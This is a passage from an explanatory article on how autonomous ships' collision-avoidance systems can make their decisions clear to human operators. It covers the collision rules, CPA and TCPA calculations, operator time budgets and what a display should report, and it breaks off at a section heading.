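# Explaining an autonomous ship's collision-avoidance decisions to human operators in time-critical situations

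## Background: collision rules, automated avoidance and the human operator

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to some degree, operate without human action. Most autonomous ships at work in 2026 can steer around other traffic by themselves, but a human operator still watches them, on the bridge or from a remote operations centre, usually ashore, and can take control. The ship's collision avoidance system is the software that assesses the traffic, chooses an avoiding manoeuvre, and then proposes it or carries it out. To intervene sensibly, the operator has to know what this system has detected, what it is about to do and why. In a close encounter, the operator may have only minutes to find this out.

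Much of what the operator has to judge predates the software. The collision rules date from 1972, and the basic test for collision risk is older than those rules.

### How an officer judges the risk of collision

In the basic test for risk of collision, an officer uses a compass to take the bearing of an approaching ship by eye, waits a while and takes it again. If the bearing has stayed the same and the ship is closer, the two ships are on a collision course. Trainee officers still have to show that they can do this. In Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *NVIC Method*, an assessment sheet for watchkeepers, the candidate takes two visual bearings of an approaching vessel. Another version from the academy adds radar, with targets more than eight miles away.

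Radar gives the distance and bearing of anything that returns an echo. ARPA, the radar's automatic plotting function, follows those echoes over time and works out each target's course and speed. AIS is a radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position and movement. AIS data can identify the ship behind a radar echo, but the system covers only ships that carry a working set, and it passes on any errors from their sensors. ECDIS, the electronic chart display, shows the ship's position among the depths and hazards, often with the radar and AIS targets on top. An officer looking out of the window can see which way another ship is pointing and whether it has begun to turn, and can also see small boats that have no AIS and return hardly any echo.

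Two numbers condense most of this. CPA is the closest distance at which two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed, and TCPA is the time until then. Let r be the target's position and v its velocity, both relative to own ship. After a time t the target will be at r + vt, and setting the derivative of its squared distance to zero gives the moment when it is nearest:

TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

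CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If v is zero, the distance never changes and TCPA is undefined.

Suppose two ships are in open water on a clear day. Own ship, an autonomous ship with an operator, is heading due north at 12 knots. The target is heading due west, also at 12 knots, and is now 3.8 nautical miles to the east and 4.2 to the north. It is therefore 5.7 miles away on a bearing of 042°, off the starboard bow. The target's relative position is r = (3.8, 4.2) and its relative velocity is v = (−12, −12), so r·v = −96 and |v|² = 288. TCPA is −r·v/|v|², which is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. By then the target will be at (−0.2, 0.2), so CPA is 0.28 miles, a little over 500 metres, and the target will pass just ahead. The compass bearing is also consistent with a close approach, since it shifts by less than three degrees over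 the next ten minutes while the distance halves.

These figures are less certain than they look on screen. If ARPA's estimate of the target's course is off by three degrees, the true CPA could be 0.13 or 0.43 miles. The formula also treats both ships as points, and its result is no longer valid once either ship turns.

### What the rules require

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, or COLREGs, tell ships what to do when they encounter each other. *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, gives the full text. Rule 7 requires a ship to use all available means to determine whether there is a risk of collision, and to assume there is one if in any doubt. The ship must treat another vessel as a collision risk if its bearing does not appreciably change. A risk may still exist when the bearing changes if the other vessel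 is very large or close. The rule also forbids assumptions based on "scanty information", especially from radar.

Rule 8 requires a ship to take avoiding action in ample time, and to make the change large enough for another ship to notice readily by eye or on radar. A ship should avoid a series of small alterations because the other ship's crew may not notice them. The ships must pass at a safe distance, and someone must keep checking this until the other ship is past and clear. The rule also requires a ship to slow down or stop if more time is needed to assess the situation, which is relevant when an operator is struggling to understand a proposed action.

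Who must act depends on the geometry. Three kinds of encounter matter here for power-driven ships in sight of one another:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A ship that comes up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam must keep clear, and it keeps that duty until it is past.
- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Two ships on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side.
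- **Crossing (Rule 15).** The ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead.

In an overtaking or crossing encounter, the give-way vessel must keep clear of the other ship, called the stand-on vessel. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action. Rule 17 at first requires the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and it must manoeuvre when the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision. In a crossing encounter, the stand-on vessel should avoid turning to port for a ship on its own port side if circumstances allow.

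In the example, own ship has the target to starboard, so own ship gives way. Suppose its owner wants at least one mile between ships. The table shows the results of three courses, assuming for simplicity that own ship turns at once and keeps its speed.

| Own ship's course | TCPA | CPA | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000° (no change) | 20 min | 0.28 miles | Target passes close ahead |
| 030° (30° to starboard) | 16 min | 1.7 miles | Own ship passes behind the target |
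| 330° (30° to port) | 28 min | 1.2 miles | Own ship crosses ahead of the target |

Both turns meet the one-mile limit on closest point of approach (CPA), so CPA alone would not have ruled out the turn to port. But that turn takes own ship across the target's bow, which it should avoid under Rule 15.

The target's officer, meanwhile, has to hold course and wait for own ship to act. While own ship's operator is deciding, that officer has to wonder whether anyone has noticed the target.

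Rule 19 changes the duties when ships cannot see one another in or near restricted visibility, such as fog. Under this rule, there is no stand-on vessel. A ship that detects another by radar alone must judge whether there is a risk of collision and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time. As far as possible, it should not turn to port for a ship forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that ship, nor turn towards a ship abeam or behind the beam. In fog, the target in the example might well turn too, so a CPA that assumes a steady course is less reliable.

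### Putting numbers on "ample time"

An experienced officer can interpret words such as "early", "substantial" and "safe distance", but someone must define them in minutes, degrees and miles before software can apply them. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, identify this as a central difficulty, because the rules were written for people and contain few figures. One of the few is the 22.5° limit for overtaking. Rule 14 gives no figure for "nearly opposite" courses, though according to Eriksen and colleagues, court decisions suggest about 6° either side.

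If the software treats 6° as a sharp limit, it classifies a ship approaching at 5° off the opposite course as head-on, and both ships must turn. At 7° it classifies the encounter as crossing, and one of the ships must hold its course. An officer on the other ship, judging by eye, may well classify the same encounter differently. Rule 14 tells a ship in doubt to assume that the encounter is head-on, so developers must also define when the software should treat an encounter as doubtful.

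The chosen numbers also affect what the operator sees. Suppose an officer would normally turn for the target in the example at 5.7 miles, but the designers have set the system to turn at 4 miles. The ship will not turn until about six minutes after the officer would have. During that time, the operator cannot tell from the ship's behaviour alone whether the system is waiting as designed or has missed the target.

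### From sensing to steering

The Japanese shipping company NYK (2025) describes a complete system of this kind. It uses image recognition and automatic analysis of radar targets to identify surrounding traffic. The software analyses the situation, displays the collision risks, draws up an evasion plan and steers the ship. The crew can switch back to ordinary steering at any time.

The planning step is the hard one to follow from outside. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a common approach in its experiments. The system generates candidate trajectories by adding different changes of course and speed to the autopilot's settings. It predicts where the other ships will go, gives each candidate a penalty for such things as collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs and departure from the planned route, and picks the one with the lowest penalty. It repeats this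 every five seconds, so a plan can change while the operator is still reading about it.

Eriksen and colleagues split the work among three layers. The top layer plans an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles. The middle layer adjusts that route for moving ships. It classifies each encounter from the geometry, the CPA and the TCPA, applies Rules 13 to 16, and holds course when own ship is the stand-on vessel. The bottom layer plans only a short way ahead and handles emergencies, including ships that ignore the rules. They suggest that this division makes the system easier for a supervisor to understand. That is plausible, but they tested the system in three simulated scenarios and not on supervisors. Both research groups modelled the same fast, agile boat, about eight metres long. A loaded cargo ship responds to the helm far more slowly, so their timings do not apply to one.

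### The operator on the bridge and ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sorts autonomous ships into four degrees, which Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, summarise:

1. a ship with automated processes and decision support;
2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board;
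3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board;
4. a fully autonomous ship.

The scale roughly indicates where the people are, but not how much they understand. Zhang and colleagues point out that even at the fourth degree, people still monitor and support the ship, usually from shore.

Japan has gone furthest in practice. The passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, which can carry 500 people, now sails in the Seto Inland Sea with an autonomous navigation system, while crew on board monitor it and respond to emergencies. In a demonstration on 10 December 2025, the organisers deliberately put other ships in the ferry's way, according to The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026). The ferry steered around them while the captain watched the route and traffic on a monitor without touching the controls. Because the event was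 staged, it shows that the system can avoid other ships but little about what a captain does when the system makes a mistake. By 25 March 2026, the ferry and three cargo ships from the same programme had all passed government inspection, The Nippon Foundation (2026) reports. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* equates their operation with "Level 4", but that term comes from the car industry's scale, where it means driving without a human under certain conditions, and is not the same as the IMO's fourth degree.

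Norway has gone further in taking people off the ship. Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, reports that the company Reach now has two uncrewed vessels sailing in the North Sea and Australian waters. Reach's vice-president told him the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel. The electric cargo ship *Marit*, designed to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, still had two people on board in July 2026 while it awaited final approval, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, notes that the IMO adopted its international MASS Code, which is voluntary for now, only in May 2026.

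Unlike an operator on the bridge, who has one ship to think about and can look out of the window, an operator ashore relies on what the ship transmits. Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, in which the operator steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors and intervenes only when necessary. The savings come from supervision, because it lets one crew look after several ships. In the Norwegian set-up that Krogness describes, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens change to a full view of that ship. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew takes over some of them.

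So the shore operator may come to the encounter in the example unprepared, having been looking at another ship a moment before. How many ships one person can safely supervise is still an open question. In *The MASS Code*, Ramidi argues that companies should base the number on the worst credible combination of events, not on the average workload. This seems right, because the average hour contains no close encounter.

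### Situation awareness, transparency and explanation

At that moment, the operator needs what human-factors research calls situation awareness, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, in this case a ship 5.7 miles off on a bearing of 042°, heading west. Level 2 is understanding what it means: the target is crossing from starboard and will pass far too close, and own ship must give way. Level 3 is projecting what will happen if own ship holds its course and if it turns to 030°. The operator of an autonomous ship needs all three levels of awareness about the system as well as the traffic, because a person may understand the encounter perfectly and still not know whether the software has assessed it correctly.

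Mica Endsley, the researcher most closely associated with the three levels, points to two remedies, transparency and explanation, which Jose and colleagues take up. Transparency means showing what the system perceives, has decided and will do. Explanation means saying why it chose that action. In the example, a transparent display would show the target, its CPA of 0.28 miles, the label "crossing, give way" and the intended turn to 030°. An operator could take in every item and still ask why the ship does not turn to port, where there is also more than a mile of room. An explanation would tell the operator that a turn to port would cross ahead of the target.

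The difference between automation transparency and explainable AI matters in practice when time is short. An operator can check a displayed course or CPA against the radar at a glance, but a reason takes reading and thought, and with three minutes left there may not be time for that. Zhang and colleagues, however, treat the two terms as names for much the same thing.

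## Working out how much time the operator has

An operator with ten minutes can weigh the system's reasons, but one with thirty seconds can hardly read them. The time budget is the time between an alert and the last moment at which the operator's intervention can still work. To calculate it, a designer finds the last moment at which a manoeuvre would still keep the ships far enough apart, then takes off the delays that the operator cannot shorten:

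time budget = time until the last effective manoeuvre − delay of the alert on its way to the operator − delay of the command on its way back − time the ship needs to respond

The operator uses this time budget to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and enter a command. The margin is the budget minus the time these steps take. If the margin is negative, the command comes too late.

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) proposes a similar test for approving autonomous ships. The response deadline, T_DL, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The operator may turn to other things only while T_DL > T_MR. Because T_MR is a maximum,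 a good average response time is not enough to pass the test. The system must also be able to calculate T_DL, because otherwise the operator has to keep judging whether it is safe to leave the controls.

### A closer encounter

In the background section's encounter, the operator had 20 minutes. The example used from here on allows less time, again in open water and clear weather. Own ship is steering north at 15 knots. The target is 3.0 nautical miles to the east and 2.8 to the north, steering west at 15 knots. It is 4.1 miles away on a bearing of 047°, which puts it on own ship's starboard side, so own ship must give way. With r = (3.0, 2.8) and v = (−15, −15), the formulas from the background section give a TCPA of 11.6 minutes and a CPA of 0.14 miles, about 260 metres.

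If neither ship changes course or speed, own ship crosses just ahead of the target. That makes small corrections dangerous. If own ship slowed from 15 knots to 14, or turned 4° to starboard, it would be almost exactly on a collision course. The large change that Rule 8 requires therefore matters for safety as well as for making the manoeuvre clear to the other ship's officer.

An alert at about this point is realistic. *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026) gives two conditions for an alert in a simulated remote operations centre in Japan. The closest point of approach (CPA) must be less than 12 minutes away, and the distance at CPA must be below 0.7 miles for a ship ahead or 0.2 miles for one in any other direction, with alternative limits based on ship length. The example meets both conditions and would have triggered the alert 24 seconds before the timing here starts.

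### What waiting costs

The table shows what two turns to starboard would achieve if own ship delayed them. It assumes that own ship turns instantly and keeps its speed, and that the target does not react.

| Time waited | Range when own ship turns | CPA after a 30° turn | CPA after a 60° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 miles | 0.92 miles | 1.93 miles |
| 2 min | 3.4 miles | 0.74 miles | 1.57 miles |
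| 4 min | 2.7 miles | 0.56 miles | 1.22 miles |
| Just under 6 min | 2.0 miles | 0.38 miles | 0.88 miles |
| 8 min | 1.3 miles | 0.19 miles | 0.51 miles |

Each minute of waiting reduces the passing distance achieved by the 30° turn by about 0.09 miles, or 170 metres. After six minutes, own ship needs to turn about twice as far to pass at nearly the same distance. After about eight and a half minutes, a 30° turn is worse than not turning, because it takes own ship back into the path of a target it would otherwise have narrowly cleared.

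The timing of the last effective manoeuvre depends on how close a pass the owner will tolerate and how far the ship may turn. If the owner wants a passing distance of about 0.9 miles and allows a turn of up to 60°, own ship has just under six minutes before it must manoeuvre.

The six minutes are a limit, and the system should not plan to use them all. A system that regularly waited that long would violate Rules 8 and 16, which require early action. The target's officer may also lose patience and turn, as Rule 17 permits, which would change every figure in the table.

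### How long people take to take over

*Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency collision* (Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025) reports a Japanese simulator experiment on what happens when an automated system suddenly hands control to an officer on board. The participants were students, officers and captains. A whiteboard hid the display until the scenario began, so they had to avoid another vessel without having followed the traffic beforehand. The researchers compared how long the participants took to respond, what they did first and whether they collided.

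The students and officers who avoided a collision responded relatively quickly. They judged that they had too little time to understand the situation, so they first tried to gain time and distance. The captains took longer because they gathered enough information to understand the situation before they acted.

A fast response can therefore mean that someone has understood the encounter or has put off trying to understand it. If a designer measures response time as the time to the first helm or engine order, the captains will look slow. The finding also suggests that an operator may need a quick way to gain time before choosing a final manoeuvre. In the example, instantly halving own ship's speed would raise CPA to 1.16 miles and TCPA to 14.1 minutes. A real ship would gain less because it loses speed gradually, but the order to slow down takes little analysis.

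The best available source for times in minutes is a survey, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, in which Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They reasoned that an ordinary ship is already somewhat autonomous to a captain resting in a cabin, because it runs without the captain until something goes wrong. Thirty-eight of the masters had answered emergency calls, about 11 each on average.

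The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency well enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for routine calls. Some answers were as high as 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 for routine calls. Nine masters said they could be ready for an emergency in five minutes, and eight of those had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. The estimates had almost no correlation with experience (−0.007).

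The survey also asked about particular calls:

| Call | Average time to take over | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

Masters most often named collision avoidance as the reason for their most stressful call. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that these calls were stressful because junior officers made them too late, since masters have dealt with such encounters many times. The stressful cases still left about five minutes to spare on average, but that figure relies on memories of tense events, and only 37 respondents answered every question. The researchers do not consider the sample representative.

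Neither study tested operators ashore. Konishi and colleagues focused on officers on board who take over one ship. The survey figure includes the walk to the bridge, which an operator already seated at a console does not have to make. But a master arriving on the bridge finds an officer who can explain what is happening. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated that officer's handover as effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. An operator who takes over from software has the alarms but no officer, and may have been thinking about another ship. Some of these differences shorten the time an operator ashore needs and others lengthen it, so nobody can get a figure for operators ashore by adding to or subtracting from the masters' three minutes.

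In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) offer the opinion that less than a minute is very likely enough for an operator ashore. They base this partly on a driving study in which seven seconds seemed to be sufficient, and they assume a control room where each operator has at most six ships and back-office colleagues take the difficult cases. The driving study is weak support because a car driver has a much smaller scene to grasp.

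At least one experiment has tested remote supervision itself. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024) gave 32 gamers and navigators either 20 or 60 seconds to intervene in simulated emergencies. Each participant first took over when the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and then had to detect such an event without that help. Participants performed worse with less time, with three vessels to supervise instead of one, and without decision support. Neither group did better overall. Because the experiment tested only 20- and 60-second windows, it cannot show how long an operator would need in an encounter that lasts several minutes.

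### Subtracting the delays

The example has to rely on assumptions because there is so little evidence about operators ashore. The table shows a prompt case and a slow one. Both assume that own ship turns at a steady 20° per minute and keeps its speed. A 60° turn then takes three minutes, and the ship must start it about 105 seconds earlier than a ship that could turn instantly.

| Step | Prompt case | Slow case | Source of the value |
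|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the last effective turn, if instant | 360 s | 360 s | Calculated and rounded |
| Ship's response | −105 s | −105 s | Calculated from the assumed turn rate |
| Alert travels to the operator | −5 s | −30 s | Assumed |
| Command travels to the ship | −5 s | −30 s | Assumed |
| Time budget | 245 s | 195 s | |
| Noticing the alert | −15 s | −15 s | Assumed |
| Understanding the situation | −60 s | −175 s | Assumed; the slow case borrows the masters' 2.9 minutes |
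| Deciding | −30 s | −30 s | Assumed |
| Entering the command | −10 s | −10 s | Assumed |
| Margin | 130 s | −35 s | |

When the TCPA display shows 11.6 minutes, the operator therefore has about four minutes at best. An operator who plans by TCPA will badly overestimate the time left, because most of those minutes come after the last moment when a turn would be effective or are spent making the turn.

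The slow operator misses the deadline by 35 seconds, but the 60° turn would still give a CPA of about 0.77 miles instead of 0.88. The deadline depends on the passing distance the owner has chosen, so a designer who reports a time budget should state that distance with it.

Even when the operator responds promptly, just over two minutes pass before the ship starts to turn, and a 30° turn would then give only about 0.66 miles. If the screen still offers the 30° turn that looked right when the alert sounded, the operator will approve a manoeuvre that no longer meets the owner's limit. The system needs to calculate its proposal for the moment when the ship can carry it out.

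The way the centre is staffed can use up more of the available time. In the arrangement Kato describes, one operator monitors the ship and reports signs of danger to a second, more senior operator, who decides when to avoid. Their conversation has to fit within the same four minutes. Most of the human response times in the table are guesses, and a company seeking approval would have to replace them with times measured on its own operators, including the slowest.

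### What a slow data link does

The link delays both the alert and the operator's command, so a delay of 30 seconds each way shortens the time available by one minute. Each minute of delay before the 60° turn reduces the CPA by about 0.18 miles.

The delay also means that the display shows old positions. The two ships in the example are closing at about 21 knots, so when a display with a 30-second delay shows the target at 2.0 miles, it is at about 1.8. Software can correct for this if each measurement includes the time the sensor took it. But the correction assumes that both ships have held their course since then, so it would miss a turn that the target began 20 seconds ago, which might be what the operator most needs to know.

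Different instruments can also have different delays. *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026), a study in which a captain monitored four vessels from replayed data, lists the ability to combine readings from different instruments among the skills an operator needs. If the radar picture in the example is ten seconds older than the camera image, the target's range will differ by about 110 metres between the two. An operator may lose seconds working out which is right, so it would be better for the software to align them.

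The delay a real link will add is uncertain. Kato's main set-up allows interruptions of no more than two seconds. In a separate experiment, 16 pilots and deck officers tried handling a ship with a 30-second communication delay. Kato then asked them which skills a remote operator needs, but did not report how much longer they took to respond.

If the link fails altogether, the operator has no time budget. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe concludes that the system on board must then decide alone and take the least risky action. That may mean carrying on for a while in mid-ocean, or leaving a busy shipping lane and stopping. He suggests keeping a copy of the ship's software ashore, fed with the same data, so that the operator can see a simulation of what the ship is probably doing. He accepts that the simulation would soon go out of date, so it could cover only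 a short break in the link.

### When the ship is slow or there is a second target

A ship that turns more slowly needs to start its turn earlier. At 10° per minute, own ship's response takes about 210 seconds instead of 105. With the other values from the prompt case unchanged, the time budget falls to about 140 seconds and the margin to about 25. At 60° per minute, which suits a small, agile craft, the budget is more than five minutes. A designer therefore cannot reuse one ship's time budget for another ship, or even an empty ship's budget for the same ship fully loaded.

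A second target can matter more, because it can rule out the best manoeuvre. Suppose another ship is one mile east of own ship and 0.6 miles behind it, also steering north at 15 knots. It poses no danger while both ships hold their course. But any starboard turn of up to 60° that clears the first target by the required distance would bring own ship within about a third of a mile of the second. A turn to port would take own ship across the first target's bow.

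The remaining option is to slow down. If own ship could halve its speed instantly, it would have to do so within about 2.6 minutes to keep 0.88 miles from the first target. After the prompt operator's 115 seconds and ten seconds of link delay, about half a minute would remain, and no loaded cargo ship can lose half its speed in that time. The operator would also have to understand a harder situation, so the assumed 60 seconds is probably too short.

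Alerting the operator earlier would allow more time to respond, but more of the alerts would be false. Rødseth and colleagues give 20 minutes as a rough response time for a crew that is asleep. To leave that much time before the last effective turn in the original two-ship example, the system would have to recognise the danger when the target was about nine miles away. At that range, an error of three degrees in the target's course shifts the predicted CPA by about a quarter of a mile, and the target has many minutes to change course.

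Porathe would ask operators only for decisions one to ten minutes ahead and leave split-second ones to the system. He also wants the system to start its preferred manoeuvre without waiting for an answer, though the operator could still overrule it. His proposal comes from desk research and he had not tried it on operators, but the arithmetic supports it. If own ship could turn 30° as soon as the alert sounded, it would secure 0.92 miles before anyone ashore had started reading. The operator would then need time only to catch a wrong manoeuvre. The system would have to recalculate the time budget from the ship's new course, because a turn in the wrong direction may leave less time than no turn.

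## Listing what the system must report

An operator with about four minutes to act cannot read everything the collision-avoidance system has calculated, so the designer should choose what to report based on what the operator has to decide.

### From decisions to information

Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at DNV, a company that sets technical standards for ships and checks compliance, used a goal-directed task analysis. This method divides each of a person's goals into decisions and asks what the person has to know to make each one. For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators and worked through the COLREGs.

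One decision in passing another ship safely is whether own ship has to give way. To make it, an officer needs to know the other ship's bearing, heading and type, and whether the two ships can see each other. When software makes the decision, the operator supervising it has less to do than the officer but needs more information, because the operator needs the same facts as well as the software's version of them and the conclusion it reached.

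The navigators could describe their current work from long experience. But very few people have spent years supervising an automated collision-avoidance system, so the part of the list about supervision must rely more on reasoning.

### Four stages of processing

In *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, van de Merwe (2023) sorts the items using a four-stage model of information processing that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Designers can use the model to decide which parts of a task to automate, but van de Merwe uses it to decide what to disclose. The system finds the objects around the ship (condition detection), assesses the risk (condition analysis), decides what to do about it (action planning) and carries out the plan (action control).

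Suppose the ship in the example is still heading north when the operator expects it to turn. The system may have missed the target, or detected it and wrongly calculated that it will pass clear. It may have planned a turn for two minutes from now. Or it may have already ordered the turn, but the rudder has not moved. All four cases look the same on the heading display, but the operator can wait for a planned turn, whereas if the rudder has not responded, the operator needs another way to steer or stop the ship. If the report follows the stages, the operator can tell which case it is.

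*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) turns the list into displays on a radar screen. For action planning, the displays show own ship's intended track over the next 18 minutes, its present and next course and speed, and the letters GW for "give way". In the paper's example of a head-on encounter, the system is about to turn 12° to starboard. An operator who sees this can ask whether 12° is enough to satisfy Rule 8.

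For condition analysis, the display colours the most dangerous target red, and colours a second ship orange if the system has to allow for it during the manoeuvre. Labels give the type of vessel and encounter. A marker around own ship shows where it can go in the next six minutes, and tables list the factors the system used to work out a safe speed. For condition detection, the display marks every target, including harmless ones, and shows the state of the sensors. In a workshop, two navigators checked the displays by describing aloud how they thought the system would resolve five encounters.

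Van de Merwe and colleagues have no separate display for action control, because they see that stage as execution without information processing. This is true of the software, but the operator also needs to know if the ship doesn't do what the software ordered, which might happen.

### The list for the example

Suppose the system plans to turn own ship 60° to starboard and waits two and a half minutes before starting, so that an operator who responds promptly has time to object. The table gives example values for each item on the list at the moment of the alert, except for the last stage, where the values are from one minute into the turn. The sensor readings and the visibility limit are invented. As in the time budget, the other figures assume that own ship turns 20° per minute and keeps its speed, and that the owner wants a passing distance of about 0.9 miles.

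| Stage | Question | Report in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition detection | What is out there, and which sensors detected it? | One target, 4.1 miles away on 047°; radar, AIS and camera |
| | What kind of vessel is it? | Power-driven, free to manoeuvre |
| | How is it moving? | Course 270° (±3°), 15 knots |
| | How good are the data? | All sensors working and in agreement; data 5 seconds old |
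| Condition analysis | Is there a risk of collision? | Yes: CPA 0.14 miles (0.03 to 0.25), TCPA 11.6 minutes |
| | What type of encounter is it, and who gives way? | Crossing; own ship gives way under Rule 15 |
| | Where is there room to manoeuvre? | Open water, no other traffic; starboard turns of 45° to 60° meet the owner's limit |
| | Are conditions within the design limits? | Yes: visibility 8 miles, minimum 3 |
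| Action planning | What will own ship do, and when? | Turn to 060° in 2 min 30 s; keep 15 knots |
| | What will that achieve? | Own ship passes behind the target; CPA 1.17 miles (1.06 to 1.29) in about 9 minutes |
| | What else did the system consider? | 30° to starboard: CPA 0.62 miles, too close |
| | How long can the turn wait? | About 4 minutes |
| | When will own ship resume its route? | After about 10 minutes, once the target is past and clear |
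| Action control | Is own ship following the plan? | Yes: heading 020°, as predicted |
| | Is the target doing what the plan assumes? | Yes: still 270° at 15 knots |
| | What result does the system now predict? | CPA still 1.17 miles |

Most of the items in the first three stages come from van de Merwe and colleagues' displays. The margins of error, the design limit, the rejected manoeuvre, the deadline and everything under action control are additions.

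The last three rows can matter as much as the plan itself. If own ship turned at only 10° per minute, perhaps because it was fully loaded, its heading one minute into the turn would be 010° instead of 020°. The predicted CPA would fall from 1.17 to 0.86 miles, which is below the owner's limit. The plan on the screen would still look sound, and the operator could detect the problem only by comparing the planned heading with the actual one.

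### Uncertainty and sensor faults

The table gives a range for each CPA because a single figure can make a sensible decision look wrong. An operator might ask why the system plans to turn 60° when a 45° turn would give a CPA of 0.93 miles and take less time. But if the target's true course is 267° and not 270°, the 45° turn gives only 0.82 miles. The 60° turn keeps the CPA above a mile across the whole range of error.

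How much uncertainty the system reports should depend on whether that uncertainty could change the decision. Suppose the radar puts the target's course at 270°, which gives a CPA of 0.14 miles, and the target's AIS reports 262°, which gives 0.43 miles. Own ship has to turn in either case, so a small mark beside the target is enough, and the operator can look into the disagreement later. If one sensor gave a CPA of 0.5 miles and the other 1.5 miles, the system could not determine whether own ship needed to act, and it would have to tell the operator at once.

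The report should include which sensors the system is working without and what it may miss as a result. A missing sensor is harder to notice than a disagreement between sensors, because an undetected target leaves no sign on the screen. *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator study in which the system used AIS alone because radar could not be connected for technical reasons. That was acceptable in a simulator with no wind, no current and three known ships. At sea, the same system would give no warning about a small boat without AIS, and an operator who did not know that radar was missing would assume from the empty screen that the water was clear.

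Van de Merwe and colleagues include sensor status in their displays. However, they left weather and technical failures out of the 70 traffic situations they built to test the displays, so those situations cannot show whether a navigator would notice a sensor failure reported in a table at the side of the screen.

### Design limits

Designers build and test every collision avoidance system for certain conditions, such as a minimum visibility or a maximum number of targets. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. In his 2023 talk, van de Merwe asks whether the supervisor should have to detect that the system has left this domain, or whether the system should report it.

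The system should monitor any condition that a sensor can measure, because fog can close in around one ship while an operator ashore is looking at another. It should also report how close the condition is to its limit, since "visibility 8 miles, minimum 3" gives the operator time to prepare, while "outside design limits" may come too late. Crossing a limit can make other items on the list wrong. If fog hides the two ships in the example from each other, Rule 19 applies, and "own ship gives way under Rule 15" is no longer correct. The system should then remove that line rather than leave it beside a warning.

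Software cannot measure every limit. It can compare visibility with a threshold, but it may not detect that a fishing fleet is moving in a way its designers never considered. The operator has to watch for such cases, and can do so only after learning what the designers left out. The screen should always show the assumption that other ships will keep their course and speed, because both the system that Aylward and colleagues tested and the planned turn in the example depend on it.

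### Explaining why the ship holds its course

When own ship must stand on, it should at first keep its course and speed. To an operator, this looks the same as a system that has failed to detect the other vessel, so the report has to give a reason for not acting.

If the autonomous system is instead on the other ship in the example, own ship is heading west at 15 knots and the give-way ship is 4.1 miles off its port bow. CPA and TCPA are unchanged. A useful report would contain this information: the ships are in a crossing encounter; the other ship must give way; it has not turned so far; own ship is standing on under Rule 17; and own ship will turn 60° to starboard in four minutes if the other ship has not acted.

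Rule 17 gives no such figure, so a designer has to derive it. If both ships turn at 20° per minute and neither turns more than 60°, the other ship has about four minutes in which its own turn can still keep the ships at least 0.9 miles apart. Once it can no longer do so, there is good evidence that it is not acting properly, and Rule 17 permits own ship to manoeuvre. A starboard turn by own ship at that moment gives a CPA of about one mile. If own ship waits about another half a minute, its turn can no longer secure 0.9 miles either.

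The system must announce the turn well before it begins. In the time budget, the prompt operator and the data link together needed 125 seconds, so the announcement must come within the first two minutes. The slow operator, on a slow link, needed 290 seconds, so even an announcement at the first alert would come too late.

The safest solution is to show the condition and a countdown from the start, and to alert the operator again at least two minutes before the turn. This does not conflict with Rule 17, which restricts the ship's course and speed, not the operator's display. But if other ships usually turn in time, the operator will see many countdowns to turns that the autonomous ship never makes, and may stop taking the countdowns seriously.

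The system must also report when the other ship's response is too small. If the other ship turns only 30° after two and a half minutes, CPA will be about 0.62 miles, and the operator needs to know that the countdown is still running despite the turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues made own ship the stand-on vessel in eight of their traffic situations, but they do not specify when the system should stop standing on.

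### What navigators asked for

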